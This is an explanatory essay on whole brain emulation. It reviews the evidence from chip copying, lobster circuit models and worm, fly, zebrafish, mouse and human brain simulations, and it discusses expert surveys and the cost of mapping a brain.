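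Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that emulating a brain requires only models of its components and data about the brain. Suppose the brain combines the colour and shape of an object into one idea by making certain neurons fire in rhythm. If the models and data are correct, the emulated neurons will fire in that rhythm too, even if no one knows what it is for. Researchers might then develop a theory of thinking by studying the finished emulation.

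If this is right, much of the pessimism about emulation concerns knowledge that emulation doesn't require. The commentator who wrote that science understands almost nothing about how electrical activity gives rise to thoughts was describing a missing theory of thinking. Scientists can lack that theory and still know a good deal about when a neuron fires.

Component models can also reduce the data needed from a particular brain. In *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene, an advocate of emulation, said that mapping every protein in an entire brain would probably be unnecessary. He expects researchers to study proteins thoroughly in representative samples to learn how to work out the numbers a model needs from what they can measure. For example, if the size of a synapse turned out to be a good guide to its strength,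 a scan that showed only sizes would be enough to set the strengths in the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation can't be achieved without "some functional understanding", because researchers need to recognise which data are relevant and know what a working emulation should do. The dispute is about how much theory emulation requires.

### Copying a chip without decoding it

People have already copied a simpler information processor, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, in roughly the way that Sandberg and Bostrom propose. The chip powered the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. A team called Visual6502 removed the chip's casing with chemicals and photographed the silicon through a microscope. According to the team's account, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), they then drew about 20,000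 components as polygons and worked out the circuits from how the polygons touched. This gave them a complete wiring diagram and a program that can run Atari games by simulating every transistor, the small electronic switch from which such chips are built. Marginal Revolution compares this method to how the economist Robin Hanson expects people to emulate human brains.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, then studied the simulated chip as if it were an animal's brain. The chip had 3,510 transistors, and its "behaviours" were three games, including Donkey Kong. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so the researchers looked only at how each one started up.

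First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors take part in simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

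Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The switching of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity across areas of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. One method did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed the cycle that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

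The case supports Sandberg and Bostrom, because the copy worked even though these methods could not explain how the chip computes. Visual6502 needed the chip's wiring and the behaviour of a transistor, but no knowledge of computer design.

But the Visual6502 team already knew how a transistor behaves. The chip has only one type, which has three terminals and always responds the same way to a given input. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse, and its parts behave partly at random. Jonas and Kording point out that nobody can yet reconstruct both the wiring and how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. Engineers had also designed the 6502 so that only the difference between on and off matters, so the team knew what it could leave out. And everyone knew that a successful copy should start the game. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong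 can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said of the chip that "we understand it on every level", unlike anything in biology.

The 6502 is therefore good evidence that people can copy a system without a theory of how it works as a whole, if they have accurate models of its components and know which details to ignore, but it is not evidence that anyone has met either condition for the brain.

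### Which details matter

Critics of emulation worry that researchers don't know which details of the brain matter, and so can't tell when a copy is good enough. People can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read because they know that the ink marks matter and the grain of the paper doesn't. But a photocopied banknote is worthless, however faithful it looks, because shops and banks check the paper too. The critics' concern is that researchers don't know whether the brain is more like the letter or the banknote.

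Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes details that a modeller could easily miss. For example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food. The learning seems to depend on neurons in which one molecular process lasts about three hours after the taste and another lasts about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data from these cells.

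Another example is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in bursts every few minutes while a mother is suckling her young. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which the bursts arise from the properties of individual cells, partly because the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which usually receive signals. The neurons were unusually easy to reach, and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Byrnes argues that for most of the brain, a modeller wouldn't know what the circuit was supposed to do and so couldn't tell whether the model was wrong.

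Advocates can answer that people don't need to explain a behaviour to check for it, because they can record what a living animal does and see whether the emulation does the same. This is a fair reply for recorded behaviour. But an emulated rat might match a real one for an afternoon and then fail to avoid food that had made it ill, and nobody would find out without running that test for long enough. Some theory of what the brain does helps because it suggests which tests to run.

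Byrnes also questions whether skipping the theory would save much work. He suspects that the brain may have about as many odd types of part as functional circuits. People who hope to skip the theory tend to assume instead that the brain combines a few types of part in a great many ways, which would make the parts easier to study than the circuits. Byrnes puts the number of functional circuits at no more than a few thousand, since only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. But the same genes have to specify the parts, so this limit doesn't show which would take longer to study. Byrnes still wants researchers to map a human connectome, because he thinks both approaches need one.

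### One rhythm from many circuits

Researchers who lack component models or brain data may try to compensate by fitting the model's unknown quantities, or parameters, to recordings from the animal. This recovers the animal's true parameters only if no other parameters would produce the same output.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this with one of the best-studied circuits in biology. A small group of neurons in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, a three-part pattern of bursts that drives muscles of the stomach. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They had five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, which makes 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, ranging from no connection at all to one that almost fixes the voltage of the receiving cell. The total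 number of circuits was

150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

The researchers simulated every circuit and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as burst length and the gaps between bursts. On all 15 measures, 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, fell within the range of the real animals. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons and every tested strength of every synapse but one.

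When Prinz and colleagues applied a stricter test, keeping only circuits within 10% of one successful circuit on every measure, they still had 633 circuits, and most synapses still varied over the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for another model of the same circuit. Even among circuits with similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the allowed range.

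As a made-up example, suppose that a lobster's rhythm depends only on the product of two synaptic strengths and is normal when the product is 16. One lobster has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. Their rhythms are identical, so a modeller can't tell from a recording of the rhythm which animal it came from. If the modeller measures both animals and uses the averages, 5 and 5, the product is 25 and the model fails, although every measurement was correct. An emulator may therefore need all the data to come from one individual. Zanichelli and colleagues report that wiring and activity data from the same animal are exceptionally rare.

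In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Thomas Nowotny and Mikhail Rabinovich questioned whether real circuits vary as much as these models do, and doubted that a database of models is the right way to find out. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, later reported that many important parameters of the crustacean circuit differ two- to sixfold in experiments. The dispute doesn't matter much for fitting, though, because even if every lobster had the same parameters, someone who had recorded only the rhythm could not tell which of the 452,516 candidates was correct.

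A modeller who wants only an ordinary pyloric rhythm under ordinary conditions can use any of these parameter sets and doesn't need the lobster's own. That makes emulation easier, but only while conditions stay ordinary. Marder's group altered the temperature, acidity and potassium levels around the circuits of crabs. The rhythm withstood large changes in all the animals, but under extreme conditions it broke down in ways that revealed how their circuits differed. A model fitted to the normal rhythm might break down at the wrong point, or in the wrong way.

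Such disturbances can also help a modeller choose between candidates. If a drug adds 1 to the first strength in the made-up example, the products become 3 × 8 = 24 and 9 × 2 = 18, so the two lobsters no longer have the same rhythm. Prinz and colleagues similarly suggested testing their circuits against the effects of neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues say that recording a brain is often not enough on its own to determine a model's parameters. They recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off, for instance with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered cells.

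A connectome would also narrow the choice, but perhaps not for the parameters that matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) examined 100 versions of the lobster model with different parameters and similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels, which a connectome doesn't show.

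Modellers can at least find out how uncertain they are. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate which combinations of parameter values were consistent with the data, rather than to find a single best fit, for a version of the crab's circuit with 31 parameters. A modeller could then simulate a new situation with many of these combinations. If the results were all much the same, the remaining uncertainty would not matter in that situation, and if they differed, the modeller would know what to measure next.

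Zanichelli and colleagues propose a similarly practical way to learn how much detail an emulation needs. They would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, using worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, and then build models of these animals to test which details can be left out. The answer might differ for a human brain, so researchers would have to check it again in larger animals.

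## What models of worm, fly, mouse and human brains have shown

Researchers have modelled the brains of some small animals and parts of larger brains. The bigger the brain, the less of it anyone has measured, and the more modellers have to infer. Most of the figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Neurons recorded at the same time |
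|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Fruit fly (adult) | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Much of the brain, but mostly not as single cells |
| Zebrafish (larva) | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | A few small sites, in patients |

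### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons in coloured ink on printed microscope images. They combined images of five different worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between neurons.

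Forty years later, nobody has built a model that researchers generally accept as an emulation of the whole worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that can crawl. But as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, signals in the model go only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches. For most ion channels, the modellers had to infer values from other animals.

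A 2024 model called BAAIWorm sends signals both ways between brain and body, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its makers modelled 136 neurons in detail but checked only five of them against electrical recordings from real cells. A program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. As with the lobster's stomach rhythm, other synapse settings might have fitted the recordings equally well.

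Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worm's biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If errors kept shrinking at the rate the researchers saw as they added data, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing in such a network corresponds to the worm's own synapses.

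Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how much a worm's wiring reveals about how signals travel between its neurons. They bred worms whose neurons can be activated by a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse at one neuron in the head and filmed the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, activating the first neuron produced a response in the second consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test.

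They then ran the same experiment in a computer model built from the connectome. They based each connection's strength on its number of synapses and estimated its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in real worms, but the overall agreement was poor. The model's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average response for every pair, was below 0. When they fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

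Neuropeptides explain part of the mismatch. A neuron can release these small protein-like molecules into the surrounding fluid, where they drift to cells it has no synapse with, so a connectome doesn't show which cells receive them. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues activated it, including three types that, according to the wiring, should not have. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those three responses were weaker or absent. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. Some of the signals arrived in less than a second, although neuroscientists had known neuropeptides mainly as slow modulators.

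The experiment used immobilised worms whose added genes made them sluggish even when free to move. The computer model relied on timing assumptions that may be wrong. It predicted the mutants' responses poorly too, so neuropeptides can't be the whole explanation. Randi and colleagues suspect that fast signalling by drifting molecules suits a very small animal and may matter less in a large brain.

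However, a model based on the measured responses predicted the activity of undisturbed worms better than models based on the wiring. Other modellers can now check their models against the same data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core set of the worm's neurons. The researchers activated each neuron in the model in turn to produce a map they could compare with Randi's. Without any stimulus, the model settled into a state that favoured crawling forwards over reversing, a bias that an earlier study had also found.

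The worm is good evidence that wiring alone is not enough to emulate a brain, but weaker evidence about what people could do with better data. People who doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, often point out that 40 years with a complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons have not been enough. For most of that time, though, researchers had little besides the wiring. They first used light to control a worm's neurons in 2005, and recording many neurons in a moving worm was difficult for years after that. The worm is also an awkward test case because most of its neurons seem to signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes.

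### A fly's brain in three lines of mathematics

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned an earlier release of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). That is about 91% of the neurons, which meets the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" in Zanichelli's report but not the 95% threshold on its website.

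Each neuron in the model is a point neuron with a voltage v and an input g, which change according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

When another neuron fires, its signal arrives 1.8 milliseconds later and changes the input by a weight w:

g → g + w, with w = s · n · W

Here n is the number of synapses from the first neuron to the second, s is +1 if the first neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is the same constant for every synapse in the brain. With no input, v drifts back to its resting value V_rest, which is −52 millivolts. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how fast this happens, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how fast the input fades. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, then v returns to V_rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

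The constant W is 0.275 millivolts. According to the equations, a single incoming spike raises the voltage by at most about 16% of w. A neuron would therefore need at least 162 synapses onto another to make it fire from rest with one spike. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

The connections and the numbers of synapses came from the microscope images. A machine-learning program inferred from the same images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and Shiu and colleagues used those inferences to choose the signs. They took the resting voltage, the threshold and the time constants from earlier studies of flies and gave every neuron the same values. They adjusted only W, setting it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube through which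 a fly eats.

The researchers had set W to make MN9 respond to sugar, so that response didn't prove the model was right. To test whether the wiring mattered, they shuffled the connection weights at random 100 times. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of the 100 shuffled versions. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring and not just on a suitable value of W.

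### What the 95% measures

News reports about virtual flies often mention an accuracy of 95%. According to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, that figure comes from announcements by Eon Systems, a start-up that later used the model. Overall, 91% of the paper's 164 predictions agreed with experiments.

The 95% may come from one large experiment in the paper. The team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of those did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

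Only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, and the model found 10 of them. Answering "no" every time would have been right for the other 92 types, or 87% of the total. Shiu and colleagues were aware of this problem and reported that the model's accuracy was 84% excluding this experiment. All of these figures concern feeding and grooming the antennae, so they do not measure how faithfully the model reproduces a whole fly.

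Some of the correct predictions were about things nobody had known. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons made the fly less likely to extend its proboscis. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water, as the model had predicted.

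The grooming circuit shows why running a model can reveal more than looking at the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. But in the model, only the first group strongly activated it, because the second also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. Recordings from flies confirmed the difference between the groups, although the team has not yet tested the explanation.

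The model's failures also have plausible explanations. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons has no effect. This may be why the model was wrong about a neuron called Phantom. It was also wrong about Usnea, a neuron that strongly affects feeding in living flies. Disrupting the processing of neuropeptides in Usnea changed the flies' behavior in the same way as silencing the neuron, so Usnea probably works partly through these chemical signals, which the model leaves out.

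The worm and fly models were tested differently, so the fly model's much better-looking results don't mean that a fly is easier to emulate. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, most of them in circuits that the worm model's makers had not singled out. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all, in two well-studied circuits that run a short way from the senses to a motor command. They consider the fly model's exact firing rates unreliable. Zanichelli and colleagues say there is still no model of the whole fly brain in which all the neurons are active at their natural resting levels.

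Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used wiring to limit what a network could learn. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, again with connections from microscope images. They let types of neuron differ, and trained the model to detect motion in film clips by adjusting 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type reacts. The training used no recordings from flies, yet the model's neurons came to respond much like real ones, in agreement with about 25 independent studies. When the researchers changed the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the match got much worse. A modeller who knows what a circuit is for can therefore infer a good deal about what its neurons do from the wiring. Knowing what the circuit is for is part of the functional knowledge that advocates of emulation hope to do without.

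### Walking flies and flies that play games

On 7 March 2026, Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. Some news outlets wrote about mind uploading. According to Troitsky Variant, the company combined five existing parts: the FlyWire map, the model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, a virtual fly body called NeuroMechFly and a program that calculates the physics. Philip Shiu, who is now Eon's chief engineer, also co-wrote Zanichelli's report.

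Eon's own contribution was to connect the parts in a loop. The virtual surroundings stimulate the fly's senses, the senses drive the neurons, the neurons move the joints, and the movement changes what the fly senses. The difficult step is from neurons to joints, because nobody had traced this fly's motor neurons to its muscles. Eon's engineers had to design and partly train a method for converting firing rates into forces. By mid-October 2026, the company had described its method in blog posts but had not published a peer-reviewed paper.

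A few weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed how misleading such a conversion can be. In a preprint about a "digital sphinx", the group connected a worm's wiring to the same virtual fly body through a small network trained to imitate a fly's walk. The creature walked convincingly, coordinating all six legs, although a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. A natural walk is therefore not evidence that the brain behind it is right. Eon's fly at least has a fly's brain, but nobody has measured how realistic the step from its neurons to its muscles is.

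A newer map should reduce the guesswork in that step. In September 2026, the journal Cell published the complete wiring of a male fly's central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, so modellers can trace the pathways from the brain to the motor neurons of the legs and wings.

The release also inspired people to post stunt videos of virtual fly brains running Doom, trading cryptocurrency and playing Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which the player slashes at blocks in time with music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could trace didn't have a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator said that the system was overtrained on one song, couldn't play others and made little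 use of what was on the screen.

In other projects, people trained a flexible AI program on top of the connectome to choose the moves, or ran backpropagation through the connectome itself. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in these cases. The sphinx supports his view by showing that almost any large network can serve as the "brain" if the trained part is flexible enough. According to Mineault, getting the whole loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

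### A transparent fish

A zebrafish larva has fewer neurons than a fly but a larger brain, and it is a vertebrate like us. It is also transparent, so researchers can film nearly all of its brain at once. In the ZAPBench project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. They also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year.

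The films are roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons in the fish. They show about one image per second, and they record calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but changes much more slowly than its voltage. A neural network trained to predict the next images did better one step ahead than over longer periods. Adding recordings from two other fish didn't improve its predictions.

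Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) traced about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the fish's brain that holds the eyes still after they move. They used this wiring to build a simple model in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs. The wiring came from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. This region must therefore be similar enough across fish for one animal's wiring to help explain another's activity.

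Another model, simZFish, simulates the reflex that lets a zebrafish larva hold its place in a current by watching the ground move below it. Its makers worked out the circuit from recordings of neurons, not from a connectome, and represented whole groups of neurons by their average activity. They gave the model a virtual body and then built a robot, which held its position in moving water guided only by its cameras. The model reproduced a useful behaviour without simulating single neurons, but it covers only one reflex, and its makers knew beforehand what the circuit had to do.

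### Mouse and rat cortex

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal over six days. The map contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected the tracing of about 1,700 axons.

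One of the best predictors of activity in this part of the brain doesn't use the wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a deep neural network on recordings from mice watching films, and also gave it each mouse's pupil position and running speed. Combining data from eight mice let them predict how a new mouse's neurons would respond to new films more accurately than a network trained on that mouse alone could. But this network is also a simulation, with no parts that correspond to the mouse's synapses, so it can't show what would happen if someone cut one.

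The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, tried to model the same area from the parts up. Its 2020 model had about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. The modellers adjusted the connections until the firing rates matched recordings from mice. In 2023, other researchers found that the model's electrical currents in the different layers of the cortex didn't match real ones, even though its firing rates did. They improved the match by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

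In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. No one has a connectome of a mouse's cortex, so the team generated the connections from data on neuron types and on how strongly different regions connect. The run shows that a computer can handle a detailed network of this size, but not that the network works like a mouse's cortex.

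The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which ran from 2005 to December 2024, had used a similar method for the cortex of rats. The project produced the simulated circuit whose two runs drifted apart within milliseconds. A later model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The modellers placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities that other researchers had measured. Software then made connections wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite, and removed many of them until the number of synapses was realistic.

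The model reproduced some experiments well, including the timing of the cortex's response when a rat's whiskers move. This was an odd test, because the model represented a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers. The modellers also filled gaps in their data with measurements from mice and older rats. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that wiring made in this way is realistic only in a statistical sense. Two cities can have the same number of streets and junctions but different layouts. Statistical wiring may be enough for studying how cortex works in general, but it could not reproduce what a particular rat had learned.

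### Networks the size of a human brain

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. Anyone who simulates a whole human brain therefore has to invent nearly all the connections.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a model of the human brain with up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The researchers used brain scans to estimate how strongly different regions connect, but such scans can't show single neurons, so they had a computer generate the individual connections. They adjusted the model to match a resting person's changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow brain activity, and it reproduced those changes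 closely.

This is a weak test of the wiring. A blood-oxygen scan takes seconds to register a change, and each point averages over tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. If hundreds of thousands of different settings can produce the rhythm of a lobster's stomach, an enormous number of different networks could probably produce the same scan. The Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them represents a specific neuron in a specific person. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations of this size as feasibility tests.

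### What the data still lack

Nearly all of these models lack measurements of synaptic strength, so modellers usually estimate it by counting synapses. Shiu and colleagues tested how much this might matter by making every synapse in their model 30% stronger or weaker. The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 88% in one case and 85% in the other, so its coarse predictions don't depend much on overall synaptic strength. But the test doesn't show whether differences between individual synapses matter, because the team changed them all by the same proportion.

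Whether a synapse excites or inhibits neurons mattered more. The neurotransmitter glutamate can do either in a fly, and the team had assumed that it always inhibits them. When they assumed instead that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. In the experiment with 106 types of neuron, the rate of false alarms rose from 1% to 16%.

Neuromodulators are even harder to include, because modellers would need to know which cells release them, how far they spread and which receptors they reach. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and none of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed accounts for them. In mice, researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but their sensors can follow only a few in a living brain. The fly model treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters.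 It therefore has no counterpart to hunger or sleepiness, which can make a real fly react differently to the same drop of sugar.

The fly model omits gap junctions because the images behind the FlyWire map don't show them. Even in the worm, researchers have often recorded them incompletely. Gap junctions can matter for behaviour. When researchers removed synapses or gap junctions from the BAAIWorm model, the simulated worm had trouble moving forwards.

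Most models also leave out glia, although some of these non-neuronal cells take part in decisions. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. The fish eventually gave up. The researchers found that glial cells built up a signal with each failed attempt, then triggered the neurons that stopped the swimming. A model with every neuron and synapse but no glia might keep swimming.

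A connectome also records the brain at only one moment. Flies can learn from experience. For example, a male that a female has rejected courts less afterwards. The synapses in the model by Shiu and colleagues never change, and each run covers one second. To make a model that learns, researchers would need to know how each kind of synapse changes with use, which they can't learn from a dead brain. For zebrafish, Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data of this kind.

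The last gap is the shortage of data on both wiring and activity from the same animal. Even in worms with the same genes, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one individual to another. The datasets from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and the ZAPBench fish avoid this problem. But in a mouse, light scatters too much for researchers to film single neurons more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the brain's surface. No foreseeable technique can record the whole mouse brain neuron by neuron, so anyone who wants to emulate one will have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their wiring and molecules.

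## How likely a human brain emulation is, and by when

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and nobody has emulated a mouse brain. Whether that makes a human emulation "unlikely" depends on the date and the standard. Sceptics may hold any of three views, each supported by different evidence: that nobody will ever emulate a human brain, that someone will but not this century, or that someone will this century but only after engineers have built human-level AI in some other way.

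The standard matters because forecasters don't all mean the same thing by "emulation". *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, defines it mainly by what the model contains. Its "biologically faithful" emulation has neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. A model could have all of these and still behave differently from the original brain, and would then fail the test used in a 2024 survey of neuroscientists.

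### Is it possible in principle?

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour.

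Survey participants imagined a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain and estimated the chance that someone could in theory use it to build an emulation with that animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the animal's own brain cells. On a related question, whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a well-preserved brain, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so that median is a poor guide to what a typical participant thought. Participants also tended to guess that their colleagues agreed with them.

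Few of the doubts were about quantum physics. When asked what else someone might need besides a static snapshot to read out a memory, 46.5% of participants chose recordings of changing brain activity, and 5.2% chose quantum-level properties.

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Ila Fiete, who directs a computational neuroscience centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that transferring consciousness could be possible. But her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge, partly because a complete map of the neurons would not explain why we feel anything. An emulation could still behave like a person even if nobody had explained that. Only 10.3% of the participants in the survey gave human brain emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved.

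### What a map would cost

A human brain takes up about 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. To trace its thinnest fibres, microscopists would need images in which each point covers a cube roughly 10 nanometres wide. A brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres contains 10²¹ such cubes, so at two bytes per cube the images would take up 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2.8 zettabytes for the largest brains. Schons estimates that all the world's digital storage in 2025 came to tens or hundreds of zettabytes.

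This problem looks manageable. One compression method shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the data for a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte). According to Schons, the finished wiring diagram would need only 1 to 10 petabytes (millionths of a zettabyte).

Tracing the neurons costs more. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but for rodents it is often still about $1,000. The totals below are just a price per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons.

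| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | $7 million | $8.6 billion |

Mammalian neurons cost more because they are longer and have more complicated shapes. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct the tracing of a fly neuron but may need 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. If the software makes a mistake with probability e at each slice, the chance that it follows a fibre correctly through n slices is

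(1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e is 0.001% and each slice is 20 nanometres thick. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, and the software traces the whole fibre correctly about 61% of the time. A fibre one centimetre long passes through 500,000 slices, and the figure drops to 0.7%.

Better software can cut this cost sharply. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would take about 100,000 person-years of human labour. Schons calculates that more recent results from Google imply an 84-fold improvement in the speed of proofreading, as researchers call the correction of tracing errors. But proofreading is not the whole cost. If it makes up a share p of the total and becomes s times cheaper, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

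(1 − p) + p/s

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. If its share is 95% and it becomes 84 times cheaper, the total cost falls to about 6% of the original. Even free proofreading would leave 5%, so a price of ten cents per neuron would also require much cheaper imaging.

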